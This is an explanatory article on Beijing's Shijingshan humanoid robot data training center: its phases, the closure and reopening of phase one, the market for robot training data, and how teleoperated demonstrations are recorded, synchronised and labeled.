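# The Shijingshan Robot Training Center in Beijing and the Service Sector Around It

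## The July 2026 report and the terms needed to follow it

The Humanoid Robot Data Training Center is in Shijingshan, a district in the west of Beijing. People there guide humanoid robots through factory, shop and household tasks and record the movements. A humanoid robot here means one with a roughly human upper body and either legs or wheels. The center's operators sell the recordings to companies that train AI models for robots. The Shijingshan center has three phases, each with a separate operator, which opened in March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026.

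Sputnik's *Inside Beijing’s Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026), published on 28 July, opens with a young trainer wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding hand controllers. A robot follows the trainer's movements, stretching out its arms, lifting a medicine box, turning it and setting it down in a designated spot. They repeat the sequence many times. Elsewhere in the center, Zhao Ran, a 22-year-old trainer, is teaching a robot to clear a table. The robot opens its gripper, picks up fruit and puts it in a box. Three cameras on its head and hands film the sequence while sensors in its body record joint angles and forces. Staff then clean and label the recordings so that companies can train models on them.

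Robotics companies used to buy the equipment, build the practice rooms and collect the data themselves. According to Sputnik, that work is now splitting off into a chain of specialized services for data collection, cleaning and labeling, model training, testing, and support once a robot goes to a workplace. Sputnik calls the result "a new, thriving service sector" and attributes the judgment to industry experts. It became known a month after the report that the center's first phase had stopped operating. The center reopened in September with different methods and partners.

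### Where the report comes from

The Russian state owns Sputnik. The people in the article gave their interviews to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily group. Sputnik is therefore retelling a Chinese state outlet's reporting on an industry that China's current five-year plan singles out for support.

The report quotes Zhao, who works at the center; Zhu Kai, its general manager; and Wu Hongxiao, an algorithm engineer in its third phase. Most of the economic argument relies on Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who is from outside the center.

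The scene is easy to believe because other reporters have described the same rooms. Sing Tao Daily's *直擊北京全國最大機械人訓練場 數百台人形機械人分班學習實操技能* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's account of its own visit in August, describes hundreds of robots practicing tasks from gripping parts to housework. The accounts differ on how many people work with each robot. Sputnik and The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* both describe one trainer beside each robot. Huanqiu's *人形机器人“上学”记*, a Chinese report from phase two, describes two. One drives the robot while the other sits at a screen, logging and checking the data, and they swap after a few hours. Hou's *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (2026) gives nearly 200 trainers for 100 robots, which fits Huanqiu's account better. The difference affects what the data cost to make, because a second person roughly doubles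 the labor behind each recording.

Statements about the market are harder to check because so many of them come from Zhu. In Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), a September article from China's state news agency, Zhu said that domestic shipments of humanoid robots reached 23,000 in the first half of the year and that fewer than 5 percent were working stably on real production lines. Zhu also said that the supply of high-quality data fit for industrial training was less than 1 percent of demand. The figures may well be right, but Zhu manages a business that sells this data. The Standard also carried the shipment and production-line figures, but it too was quoting Zhu, so its report adds no confirmation. Xinhua wrote in its own voice that "an entire industry" was forming around the teaching of robots, but this adds little support because it is the same claim Sputnik, another state outlet, made.

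### Why robots are short of data

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. Chatbot developers could train their models on text that people had spent decades putting online for their own reasons, but developers of embodied AI have no comparable record of physical work. *财经聚焦｜超70家启用，“机器人学校”正加速落地* (黄, 孟 and 杨, 2026), a Xinhua report, explains that nobody had systematically collected, processed and stored data from real tasks in real surroundings.

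Existing videos of people doing chores leave out much of what a robot needs, such as the angle of each joint and the pressure of the fingers. The most direct way to teach a robot to move is with recordings of movements made on a body like its own. Li (2026) reported in *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems* that to grasp an object at the Shijingshan center, a robot has to locate it by sight, work out its distance and orientation, and grip it with the right amount of force. Somebody has to record such movements on purpose, and an hour of recorded folding takes at least an hour to make.

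The center usually uses teleoperation, the direct control of a robot by a person. The person may use a headset and hand controllers, as in the medicine-box scene, or an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that transmits the wearer's movements to the robot. A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task from start to finish. For the medicine box, it runs from the first reach to when the gripper lets go, and it pairs the data from the robot's cameras and sensors with the robot's movements. A robot trainer is the person who performs or guides the task. Some sources call this person a "data collector", and China officially recognized both trades in September 2026.

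During "training", a trainer steers the robot, which mostly records the demonstration. Chinese coverage is full of schools, pupils, textbooks and graduation days, which suggests that the robot gets a little better with each attempt, but the learning happens afterwards, when engineers train a model on the accumulated demonstrations. The recordings are worth money to people outside the center because the improved model can go into many robots, including ones that were never there.

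It is also why the work is so repetitive. A single demonstration covers one box in one position, and a model trained only on that will probably fail when the box moves. Zhu told The Standard that even one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) estimates that a simple grasp takes hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Our China Story's *Robot Trainer* gives thousands to tens of thousands of repetitions for each set of actions, with trainers varying the angles and positions. These are rules of thumb from people in the industry. The number must depend heavily on how much variety the robot has to handle and what failure rate its owner will accept.

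Estimates of the worldwide gap are even less precise. Gasgoo puts the stock of usable, high-quality data from real robots at a few hundred thousand hours and the shortfall at tens of millions of hours, or even billions. The existing stock would cover about 1 percent of the need at the low end, close to Zhu's figure, and a few hundredths of 1 percent at the high end. Researchers with no training center to fill also see a shortage. Hao-Shu Fang, whose team released a robot dataset for free, said in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that the field was at "the very initial stage" compared with language models. But a range this wide is of little use to someone deciding how many training centers to build, and it doesn't specify whether "demand" means the data developers want or the data they would pay for.

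### Robot training as a producer service

A producer service is a service that one business sells to another as an input to production. In equipment testing, for example, a water pump manufacturer pays a laboratory to run a new model under load until something breaks and report what broke. The family that later buys the pump never deals with the laboratory, but the pump's price includes the testing fee. Services that people buy for themselves, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, are consumer services.

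According to Sputnik, Chen argues that robot data training is a producer service, like the pump laboratory's work, because consumers never see it and it is an intermediate step in developing a product, training a model and putting a robot to work. This classification seems right, since households have no use for the training recordings. But it isn't enough to support the headline, because it doesn't show how many clients the service has or whether it makes money.

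Outsourcing can make a new service sector appear in economic statistics without anyone producing more data. If a robot maker employs forty people to record demonstrations, the statistics will generally count them as part of manufacturing. If the company dismisses them and buys the same recordings from a specialist, the work counts as services instead. The change matters only if the specialist does the job better or more cheaply.

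Zhu argues that it does. Zhu told Huanqiu that in-house collection resembled production in small workshops and yielded data of uneven quality, whereas a large center can standardize the work and serve the whole industry at low cost. In Hangzhou, a national base for embodied AI offers companies shared rooms, equipment and computing. One tenant is the motion-capture firm Chingmu, whose founder, Zhang Haiwei, said in Xinhua's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026) that the training data for a single application could once cost a company more than 10 million yuan, about 1.5 million US dollars. Xinhua's later *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) translates the figure as "tens of millions of yuan", but the Chinese wording is closer to the lower figure. Zhang's remark is good evidence that collecting data alone was expensive, but weaker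 evidence of how much sharing saves, because Zhang gave no price for the same data today and speaks as a tenant of the base.

If several customers can use the same recordings, a center spreads the cost of each demonstration over many buyers, and no single robot maker could match its price. If each buyer needs recordings made with its own robot, objects and layout, the center is more like a contractor doing one company's in-house work at another site.

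### The service sector and the service jobs

The "service sector" in Sputnik's headline is the business of training robots. The headline does not mean that robots are taking over waiting tables or cleaning hotel rooms, although some of them practice such tasks.

Service jobs are only part of what the robots practice. Zhu's center sorts its tasks into industrial production, commercial services and household services, covering nearly 16 areas of application. Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025), an official notice on the opening of phase two, listed 16 scenarios under manufacturing, smart homes, elderly care and 5G. In one drill that Xinhua reported, a robot practices the factory job of placing circuit boards onto a production line, while the people recording it provide a service.

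Some robots have already finished their training and gone to work. Xinhua described unstaffed convenience pods with a robot behind the counter, already open at sites such as Beijing's Summer Palace. Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) reports that a robot school in Hangzhou has placed four of its first thirty robots. One guides museum visitors, one gives tours of the school, one inspects a Nestlé workshop and one plays the piano in South Korea. None of these jobs is part of the sector Sputnik had in mind, but they matter to it indirectly because companies will not keep paying to train robots that nobody can use.

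### What would make it a sector

A producer service can consist only of scattered pilot projects. The evidence for calling it a sector would be specialized suppliers, paying customers, and repeat business.

Suppliers are the easiest to find. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted more than 70 training grounds for embodied AI in operation at the end of June 2026. Another 46 were under construction or planned, according to Xinhua's *中国经济看“新”丨人工智能训练师走俏，具身智能产业“解锁”新图景* (2026). 黄 and colleagues reported that eight of the operating sites were in Beijing and 14 were in Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou. Smaller firms have grown up around them. Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* mentions data-collection companies that hire their workers through outsourcing. Chingmu told Xinhua that its orders had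 roughly doubled in a year, to some 50 million yuan in the first half of 2026. The number of sites is only a rough guide to the number of independent suppliers, because a training ground may be a local government's project or a robot developer's own facility.

Paying customers are a stricter test, partly because good data are also available for free. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics gives away RoboMIND, which contains more than 300,000 recorded movements by two-armed robots across more than 700 tasks. Demand for it is very high, and Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, reported that downloads had doubled within a month. Fang told IBM that free and commercial collections complement each other, because the free ones serve as common benchmarks and the commercial ones add scale and the unusual cases that matter to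 a particular product. That leaves room for a paid market, though perhaps a smaller one than talk of a data shortage implies. 黄 and colleagues found that most training grounds get their income mainly from selling data, but that those sales alone hardly cover the sites' costs. It therefore matters a good deal who the Shijingshan center's customers are and whose money they spend.

Repeat sales would be the best evidence that the center's recordings improve robots, and they are the hardest to see from outside. A company may buy one batch out of curiosity or to have a deal to sign at a trade fair, but it will buy a second if the first made its robots better. In July Zhu expected the center to sign its first overseas data deal in September, at a services fair in Beijing where a platform for cross-border data sales was due to open. The platform opened, and Beijing Youth Daily's *北京石景山人形机器人数据训练中心全面升级*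 (2026) described it as ready to handle everything from listing a dataset to delivering it abroad, but named no foreign buyer. The industry still made its money mainly by selling datasets in September 2026, when Wang Maolin, co-founder of a Shenzhen platform for embodied AI, said training grounds should move next toward what Xinhua translates as "training-as-a-service". The supplier would produce the data, train the model and check the results in use, which would give customers a reason to keep paying.

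## How the center was built, and why its first phase closed and reopened

### The district's plan

The Shijingshan center began as one of 22 tasks in a local industrial plan. The district government's 2024 draft for comment, *石景山区人形机器人产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）（征求意见稿）*, covered subjects ranging from mechanical hands to robot insurance. Its sixth task was a platform for robot data. Universities and leading companies would record movements by teleoperation and by motion capture, which tracks a person's body with cameras or sensors, and develop better ways to clean and label the data. The task also called for opening up the data and had no sales target.

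Much of the plan was about attracting companies. The draft aimed for at least 50 major ones by the end of 2025. The version released in October 2024, when the district had 16, lowered this target to 30, according to the Shijingshan District government's *Core Industrial Revenue of Humanoid Robot Industry in Shijingshan Expected to Exceed* (2024). The revenue goal stayed at 1 billion yuan, roughly 150 million US dollars, and the district still wanted at least four shared platforms for the industry. Having promised four platforms in little more than a year, the district had a reason to open one quickly, whether or not it knew who would buy the data.

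In January 2025, the Shijingshan District government announced a humanoid robotics industry base and reported 17 core companies (*Shijingshan District to Establish Humanoid Robotics Industry Base*, 2025). Phase one opened two months later.

### Phase one: RealMan's robots in an old steelworks

The first site was in Shougang Park, on the grounds of a former steelworks. According to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025), it covered about 3,000 square meters and had more than 100 robots. The robots assembled parts in mock workshops, cleaned bathrooms, arranged bed sheets and harvested tomatoes on balconies. The district provided the venue and funding, and Ruiqing (Beijing) Robotics supplied the equipment, staff and operating team.

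Later coverage attributes most of Ruiqing's role to RealMan Robotics, a maker of robotic arms and wheeled robots founded in 2018. Tao (2025), in *RealMan launches humanoid robotics data training center*, described RealMan as the core provider of technology and equipment and as central to daily operations, and reported 108 robots on site. Coverage from September 2026 adds a third company, Zhongguancun Tongli. Beijing Daily's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级改造* (2026), published on 4 September, named Tongli as phase one's operator. Yicai's *具身赛道“遮羞布”被揭开* (2026), an account of a visit a week later, called Tongli the project's lead company and RealMan the original operator.

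These descriptions are consistent if Tongli led the project, RealMan ran the rooms day to day and Ruiqing formally supplied the staff and machines. An employee of a robot maker told Yicai that local governments and manufacturers may set up a joint company to run such a center. Ruiqing may have been such a company, but its connection to RealMan is unconfirmed. RealMan was the main technical partner in practice, since it owned most of the robots and they were removed when it left.

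The machines were humanoid only in a broad sense. *Advanced humanoid robot training marches ahead*, a China Daily article reposted by BCCCI, calls them "wheeled robotic arms", and Yicai describes two-armed robots that could raise and lower themselves. They suited the purpose of phase one. Zhu, the general manager, told Global Times that this phase was meant to collect basic operating data from "desktop robots", as quoted by Sputnik.

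The commercial goals were much more ambitious. When phase one opened, its backers planned to trade more than 1 million data entries a year and deliver over 50 industry-specific solutions, Yicai reported. The center counts its output in data entries, which vary in length. The district also expected the local market for robot data services to reach 5 billion yuan (over 700 million US dollars) within three years, according to National Business Daily's *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？* (2026). That is five times the district's 2025 revenue target for its whole humanoid robot industry.

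### Phases two and three: walking robots, then touch

According to Humanoid Guide's *Inside China's largest humanoid robot training centre*, phase two opened in September 2025 with a different robot maker, Leju Robotics, which built the site with the local government. About 100 of Leju's Kuavo robots, which are 1.66 meters tall and walk on two legs, practice in full-scale copies of workplaces and homes. The Beijing Municipal Government reported a floor area of 10,000 square meters and an output of more than 6 million data points a year.

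Phase one collected simple movements, which phase two combines into longer jobs. At the opening, the robots had more than 20 atomic skills, basic actions such as grasping or placing, and used them in jobs such as sorting materials, packing products and returning empty boxes to storage. Walking complicates the recordings because the robot has to keep its balance while its arms work.

The district unveiled phase three at the end of March 2026. Its lead companies are Beijing Shijingshan Science and Technology Innovation and Tashan Technology, and Sputnik names Tashan as the operator. Phase three is mainly about touch. A camera can show a robot where an egg is but not how hard the gripper is pressing on it, and the gripper often blocks the view at the moment of contact. Tashan's robots therefore practice on eggs, potato chips and tofu while sensors record how each object gives way and springs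 back. According to Sputnik, robots in phase two learn what to do once they have detected an object, and those in phase three learn how much force to use.

Phase three also has robots from many manufacturers. The earlier phases relied on a few models from a single brand, according to the China Daily article that BCCCI reposted. This was a limitation for a center that wanted to serve the whole industry, because robots differ in arm length, number of joints and hand shape, and recordings made on one body often transfer badly to another. Engineers call these differences the embodiment gap. Dong Jianqiang, a senior engineer at Tashan, said in *Beijing's Shijingshan district kicks off the third phase of its humanoid robot training center* (Guo and Wang, 2026) that training each design separately made skills hard to transfer. Tashan's engineers try a task in simulation before having people record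 it on real machines.

| Site | Opened | Main organizations | Floor area | Robots | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | March 2025 | District government, Ruiqing, RealMan, Zhongguancun Tongli | About 3,000 m² | 108, mostly RealMan's | Basic movements |
| Phase two | September 2025 | District government, Leju | 10,000 m² | About 100 Kuavo walking robots | Longer tasks in complex settings |
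| Phase three | March 2026 | Shijingshan Science and Technology Innovation, Tashan | No separate figure | More than 100, many makes | Touch and other sensing |
| Phase one, reopened | September 2026 | Luster, Zhongguancun Tongli | About 1,500 m² | Far fewer than before | Recordings of people, simulated scenes |

Two more phases are planned, and accounts of them differ. In March 2026 the plan for phase four was to use "data collection gloves", according to a Beijing News report cited in the article that BCCCI reposted. Such gloves can record a person's hand movements without a robot. In July Zhu told Global Times that phases four and five would support the training of foundation models for embodied AI, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular robots and tasks. The two descriptions are compatible, since foundation models need a great deal of data and gloves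 are a simple way to collect it. The plan may also have changed between March and July.

### The closure

On 28 August 2026 Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported that Beijing's first humanoid robot data training center had stopped operating and that RealMan had recently withdrawn. It published the company's explanation the next day in *睿尔曼智能回应停运机器人数采中心* (2026). The report referred to phase one, which had been called Beijing's first such center since it opened. Phases two and three kept operating, so the headline made the closure sound larger than it was. But phase one did shut down completely, and RealMan took about 100 robots with it when it left.

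Nobody has published the exact date the robots left. China News Service's *北京：人形机器人“岗前培训”进行时* (2026), a set of photographs dated 10 August, shows trainers and robots folding clothes, sorting parcels and cooking. The captions mention more than 100 robots and ten types of setting, which fits phase one, since phase two had 16 types. If the captions were up to date, the robots left within the following 18 days. But they don't name the phase, and agencies often reuse old descriptions of a place.

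There were signs of a split well before August. Yicai found in company records that RealMan had moved its registered address from the training center to Beijing's Chaoyang district in late May. The same month, a data platform that RealMan had helped build in Changzhou, in eastern China, started work. Together, these events suggest that RealMan was already leaving when Sputnik's report appeared in July. The address change alone would be weak evidence, because a company preparing to list on the stock market may have other reasons to move.

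### Three explanations

RealMan's company secretary told an investor that leaving the Beijing site was "an important upgrade" of the company's data strategy, according to Beijing Business Today's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心停止运营* (2026). In this account, the Beijing site was version 1.0. It had proved that the method worked and had accumulated on the order of ten million recorded movement segments, but it was still a laboratory, and its mock rooms were too tidy to prepare robots for real ones. Version 2.0 is in Changzhou, where RealMan plans to place more than 100 remotely controlled wheeled robots in real workplaces. Just over 30 were at work in factories and warehouses by late August.

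The dates support part of this, since Changzhou had been running for about three months when the news came out. But a company can open a second site without emptying its first, and a planned handover would probably have had a successor ready to move in. RealMan also had reason to reassure potential investors, because it had begun preparing for a stock listing that same month. Its fuller reply, in China.com's *睿尔曼智能：人形机器人数据训练中心调整是公司数据战略的重要升级* (2026), mentions both those preparations and its operating profit in 2025.

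Zhongguancun Tongli blamed RealMan's work. Its manager told Yicai that the original aim had been to get the whole data process running first, then move on to large-scale collection and model development. The manager said RealMan had missed its targets because the data fell short on quality and precision and its teleoperation method did not suit the center's next stage. The manager called the departure a matter of technical direction and choice of partner. Tongli had its own reasons to give this account, since it led a project that had just lost nearly all its robots and was about to present new partners to the public.

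A Tongli manager told Yicai that RealMan said it had sold some of the data, but "we had no way to verify it". The manager added that income from data was too low relative to the site's running costs. If Tongli, the lead company, couldn't check its partner's sales, outsiders are unlikely to find out how close phase one came to trading a million entries a year.

People in the industry also told Yicai that RealMan and the local government disagreed about their cooperation. This account has the least support of the three. The sources were anonymous and did not say what the disagreement was about, and a RealMan founder did not reply when Yicai asked about the closure. A disagreement is still plausible, because the district had paid for the venue and announced ambitious sales targets. If the two sides disagreed over poor results or the cost of new equipment, each could easily have given one of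 the other two explanations in public.

RealMan and Tongli both described data that cost too much for what it was worth. RealMan told Southern Metropolis Daily that much laboratory data never reaches practical use, which makes each usable recording expensive, and Tongli complained of low income and high running costs. They differ mainly over whether RealMan chose to leave or failed to deliver. Most likely, the first method disappointed both companies and they then fell out over what to do next, but the public evidence is not enough to establish who ended the arrangement.

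The cause of the closure matters for the rest of the center. Yicai's *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* (7 September 2026) describes the closure as a danger signal for other sites of the same type. That follows if RealMan is right about mock rooms. Phase two would then share the weakness, because people there also steer robots through copies of workplaces. If the problem was RealMan's precision, a better operator could use the same method successfully. If the cause was a quarrel with the district, other centers could learn very little about the method from the closure.

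### The reopening

Phase one reopened in September 2026 during Beijing's annual services trade fair, less than two weeks after the first reports of its closure. It now occupies just over 1,500 square meters, about half the original area. Luster (凌云光), a machine-vision company, now leads it with Zhongguancun Tongli, and Beijing Youth Daily reported that more than ten other companies were taking part.

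Yicai's reporter also found fewer mock workplaces, far fewer robots, and staff who mostly wore motion-capture suits or other recording devices. Beijing Daily's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级亮相* (2026) describes people walking, stepping around obstacles, and lifting and setting down boxes while the equipment records them. Engineers then load the data onto a robot, which is trained further before it starts work in a factory. Shi Guangyao, a regional manager at Yuanke Shijie, which provides the site's technical support, said that this method yields better data than the previous one, and more of it per hour, and that the recordings suit robots of different brands. These are a supplier's claims from the week of the launch, before anyone had had time to test them on customers' robots.

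The site has also installed a ring of cameras that film a scene from many angles. Software turns the images into a moving 3D reconstruction, which the operators call a 4D Gaussian light field because it adds time to the three dimensions of space. The operators want to use these reconstructions with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, to generate many variations of a task without recording each one. Tongli's manager told Yicai that phase two is for training groups of robots and that phase one now handles a mixture of equipment and data types. This gives the two sites different jobs, whereas their jobs barely differed when each kept about 100 robots of one make in mock rooms. The change also brings phase one closer to the 2024 draft, which already listed motion capture alongside teleoperation.

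The new name, Shijingshan District Embodied AI Training Center, appeared at the fair and became official at a ceremony on 21 September. *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心完成2.0升级 “石景山区具身智能训练中心”揭牌* (华, 2026) calls the result version 2.0. RealMan, a former partner in the original project, also describes Changzhou as version 2.0 of that project.

### The official figures

The size most often given for the center is 10,000 square meters, but sources have used that figure for different areas. The Beijing Municipal Government used it for the training center that opened as phase two. Half a year later, after phase three had opened, Guo and Wang used "over 10,000" for the whole facility. Phases one and two alone should have totaled about 13,000 by then, so "over 10,000" is true but doesn't show how much phase three added. Phase one's area has since halved.

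Counts of training scenes vary even more. Phase one had 10 and phase two had 16, but Zhu told Global Times in July 2026 that the center had built more than 600. Zhu must have been counting something smaller than the district was, perhaps individual task setups rather than types of workplace.

On 4 September Beijing Daily reported that the center had nearly 270 robots working "at full capacity" and producing nearly 20 million high-quality data entries a year. It also reported that phase one was under renovation because its original partner had moved out, so any robots working at full capacity that week were in phases two and three.

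The figure of 270 could be right for phases two and three. Phase two has a hundred-odd robots and phase three has more than 100, so they would reach 270 if phase three had about 150. The Chinese unit also covers "sets" of equipment, so the count could be generous. RealMan's 108 robots would have brought the total above 300. If the published counts for each phase are accurate, 270 fits the center better after RealMan left than before.

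The figure of 20 million entries a year is harder to reconcile with the closure. Sing Tao Daily had already printed it on 18 August, ten days before the news about phase one. If the figure included phase one, it should have dropped once the robots were gone. RealMan's roughly ten million segments over some 17 months is about 7 million a year, although a segment may not be the same thing as an entry. If the figure never included phase one, phase three would have to supply about 14 million entries a year, more than twice as many as phase two. With 150 robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, each robot would have to produce an entry every 75 to 80 seconds. Short touching and gripping exercises could perhaps reach that rate, but they would leave little time for putting objects back, fixing faults or discarding bad attempts.

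Phase two's figure of 6 million entries is easier to interpret because it refers to one site and one type of robot. It equals about one entry every two minutes for each of 100 robots. Even this figure is probably a planned capacity, since the Beijing Municipal Government published it in October 2025, only a few weeks after phase two opened.

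## How people record tasks on the robots

In phase two, Zhao Ran guides a robot as it picks fruit off a table and puts it in a box. Before a company can train a model on that movement, people have to specify the task, furnish a mock room, record many attempts, and check and label them. Reporters have described the rooms in more detail than the recorded files, so the best guide to the files is the documentation that Leju, phase two's robot maker, publishes for recordings made on its Kuavo robots. Leju Robotics' *LET* covers more than 1,000 hours of these recordings, with folders for cleaning countertops and decluttering desks. Leju also leads OpenLET, a community that shares robot datasets and had more than 70 members in May 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Virtual Dynamix joins the OpenLET Working Committee* (2026). Leju doesn't say how much of this data comes from Shijingshan, and the sample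 label in LET is from a center in the Yangtze River Delta, so the Shijingshan files may differ in the details.

### The request and the room

Beijing Daily reported that phase two trains its robots according to what companies need. *高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), the Beijing economy and information technology bureau's list of datasets wanted in the city, gives an idea of such needs. One item is for teleoperated recordings for humanoid robots in logistics and warehousing. Each recording should include video, a written instruction, the path of the movement and the state of the robot. The video must have no missing frames, and the movements should be fast, accurate and consistent across varied surroundings.

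Someone then has to turn the request into instructions that every trainer follows in the same way. Leju's labels include a written description of the starting scene. In the coil-sorting example, coils of several colors lie in the middle of a table, with material boxes on both sides and the robot behind it. Instructions for packing fruit might call for two apples and an orange in the middle and an empty box on the right, with the task finished once the fruit is in the box and both grippers are open. The ending needs as much care as the start, because if one trainer stops with a gripper still over the box and another returns both arms to rest, a model trained on both kinds of recording has no consistent ending to copy.

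Recording takes place in one of the mock rooms, or cells, that fill both floors of phase two. Staff change or adjust the cells every few days, sometimes after only a few hours, according to Huanqiu. Some tasks are harder than they look. Han Weiqi, a trainer, told Huanqiu that a zipper on a case kept catching at the corner, and a single snag ruined the attempt. Han experimented for a long time before finding a movement that worked.

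### From hand movements to joint angles

When a trainer uses a headset and controllers, the system tracks each hand with six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The robot moves by turning motors at its joints, so software has to convert these numbers into joint angles that would put the gripper where the trainer wants it. Engineers call this calculation inverse kinematics. Each Kuavo arm needs seven angles, one for each joint: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist.

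A simplified arm with two 30-centimeter links and no wrist shows how this works. If an apple is 45 centimeters from the shoulder, the elbow angle θ is given by cos θ = (30² + 30² − 45²) / (2 × 30 × 30) = −0.125, so θ is about 97 degrees. For an apple at 50 centimeters, it is about 113 degrees. A trainer who reaches 5 centimeters farther opens the robot's elbow by about 16 degrees, and the shoulder also has to turn to keep the gripper on course. The real arm has seven joint angles to meet six requirements, so the elbow can swing up or down while the gripper stays still. The software selects one of these postures and repeats the calculation many times a second.

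An exoskeleton avoids most of this because it reads the angles of the wearer's joints and the robot copies them. Leju Robotics' *LET* (2025), a companion release with touch and force data, lists a wearable device with 14 joints, as many as the robot has in its two arms. The trainer also controls the robot's elbow, which helps when the arm has to reach around something. But human and robot arms differ in length, so the same angles put their hands in different places, and the trainer has to correct for this by eye.

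The Kuavo's legs matter less to the finished data than phase two's emphasis on walking robots suggests. The raw recording includes 12 leg joints. *Datasets*, the documentation for a competition called the Kuavo Data Challenge, describes a training format that keeps only the 14 arm joints and two grippers or hands. For a job like clearing a table, a wheeled robot with the same arms could have supplied nearly all the data in such a file.

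### What the robot records

The robot first saves everything in a log that timestamps each sensor reading. At any moment during the fruit task, the log can include the following.

| Data | Contents |
|---|---|
| Color images | One view from the head and one from each wrist |
| Depth images | The distance to the surfaces in each view |
| Joint measurements | Angle, speed, acceleration and motor current for the arms, legs and head |
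| Balance | Rotation, acceleration and orientation of the body |
| Commands | Target angles for the arm joints and target openings for the grippers |
| Gripper state | Opening, speed, current, and a code for moving, in position or holding an object |
| Touch and force, on robots with these sensors | 72 pressure readings per finger, plus forces and torques in three directions |
| Label, which staff add later | The task, the scene, and the start and end of each step |

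The log records the command separately from what the robot did, because the two often differ. On Leju's gripper scale, 0 is fully open and 100 is fully closed. A trainer picking up an orange may command 100, but the gripper stops at perhaps 60 because the orange is in the way. The gap between the numbers, together with a rise in motor current, indicates that the gripper is squeezing something and serves as an indirect measure of force. Sputnik reported that the center's robots have force sensors, but Leju's standard format records the gripper's motor current rather than force. Direct force readings appear in the separate touch release.

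Images take up nearly all the space. In the competition's format, three uncompressed color images of 640 by 480 pixels need about 2.8 million bytes, while the arm and gripper positions and the matching commands fit into 128 bytes. Compression greatly reduces the total. Leju contributed to *RoboCOIN* (2025), an open collection of more than 180,000 demonstrations from 15 robot platforms. One of its Leju tasks, *leju_robot_moving_parts_h*, has 162 recordings at 30 frames a second and takes up 14.5 gigabytes. The recordings average about 48 seconds and 90 megabytes each, or nearly 7 gigabytes an hour.

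Leju's largest documented set of factory tasks was recorded at a lower rate, 10 frames a second. *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, a 2026 technical report published under the company's formal name, Lejoin Intelligence, describes 58,780 recordings totaling 680 hours, or about 42 seconds each. The Beijing list asks for at least 30 frames a second when a robot hand does fine work, so this set would fail that requirement. Ten frames may be enough for moving boxes, but an object can start to slip and fall out of the robot's grip in the tenth of a second between images.

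### Why the timing has to match

The cameras, motors and touch sensors send data at different rates and with different delays. If the gripper approaches an apple at 30 centimeters a second and each image gets a time stamp 100 milliseconds late, then when the trainer closes the gripper around the apple, the file pairs the closing command with an image in which the gripper is still 3 centimeters away. A model trained on many such files would learn to close the gripper too early.

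In April 2026 Leju announced an updated system, "training ground 2.0", and promised that it would keep all signals within 10 milliseconds of one another, according to Datayuan's *在“数据荒漠”上修路* (2026). At the same speed, that leaves an error of 3 millimeters. The Beijing list allows 16 milliseconds for fine hand work, or about 5 millimeters. Neither error would matter much with an apple, but 3 millimeters is enough to make a USB plug hit the casing instead of the socket. In practice the error would be smaller, because a trainer would approach a socket far more slowly.

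If someone notices a constant delay, engineers can correct it by shifting the whole stream by the same amount, but a delay that keeps changing is much harder to correct.

### Checking and labeling

The second trainer, who watches the data on a screen during the recording, can catch a frozen camera or a dropped apple immediately. Leju used a more formal process with four stages for its factory dataset. An operator recorded the task, an annotator labeled it, a reviewer compared the recording and labels with the intended procedure, and a manager approved the result. Rejected work went back one stage. Software then filtered the recordings again, according to Leju Robotics' project page, *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*.

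A recording can look fine on screen and still be useless for training. *Open-sourcing GO-1*, an account by the research lab OpenDriveLab of collecting data with more than a hundred robots, recommends a replay test. Staff put the robot and objects back in their starting positions, replay the recorded movement and check whether the result matches. If the gripper misses an apple it picked up the first time, the recorded commands don't reproduce what the cameras saw, perhaps because of a timing fault or a loose joint. A replay takes about as long as the original recording, so a large center could realistically test only a sample.

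One item on the Beijing list allows a defect rate of 2 percent. At that rate, phase two's claimed 6 million entries a year would include 120,000 defective ones.

Labeling starts with cutting the recording into steps. For the fruit task, these might be "pick apple from table", "place apple in box" and so on. The sample label in LET gives the start, end and duration of one step, picking up a coil. The start and end are 174 milliseconds apart, but the listed duration is 233 milliseconds. This may be a harmless slip in a manual's example, but a simple automatic check would have caught it.

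Deciding where a step begins is harder. "Pick" could start when the arm starts moving or when the gripper touches the apple. RoboCOIN's Leju task also lists "grasp" and "pick" as different actions. Another item on the Beijing list is for labels to agree more than 95 percent of the time, which is possible only if everyone uses the same definitions. Guo and Wang named the lack of standard labeling as one of the problems phase three was meant to address.

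Companies also differ in how much labeling they want. Leju gave each recording in its factory dataset one instruction and did not label the individual steps. Robbyant, a robotics AI company, had people cut 20,000 hours of video into basic actions and then had an AI model write the descriptions, according to its paper *LingBot-VLA*. This spares people much of the writing, but they still have the tedious job of finding where to cut.

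Finally, software converts the log into a format for training. The competition's tool lets users choose which cameras to keep and whether to include depth data. If the center keeps its original logs, it can prepare another version for a different client without recording the task again.

### Varying the scene and keeping failures

If the apple is always in the same place, a model can learn to repeat one arm movement and make little use of the camera images. Trainers therefore change the lighting, put obstacles in front of a cup or change its contents, as Hou reported from phase two. They are trying to improve generalization, which means success with objects, places or conditions that weren't in the training data.

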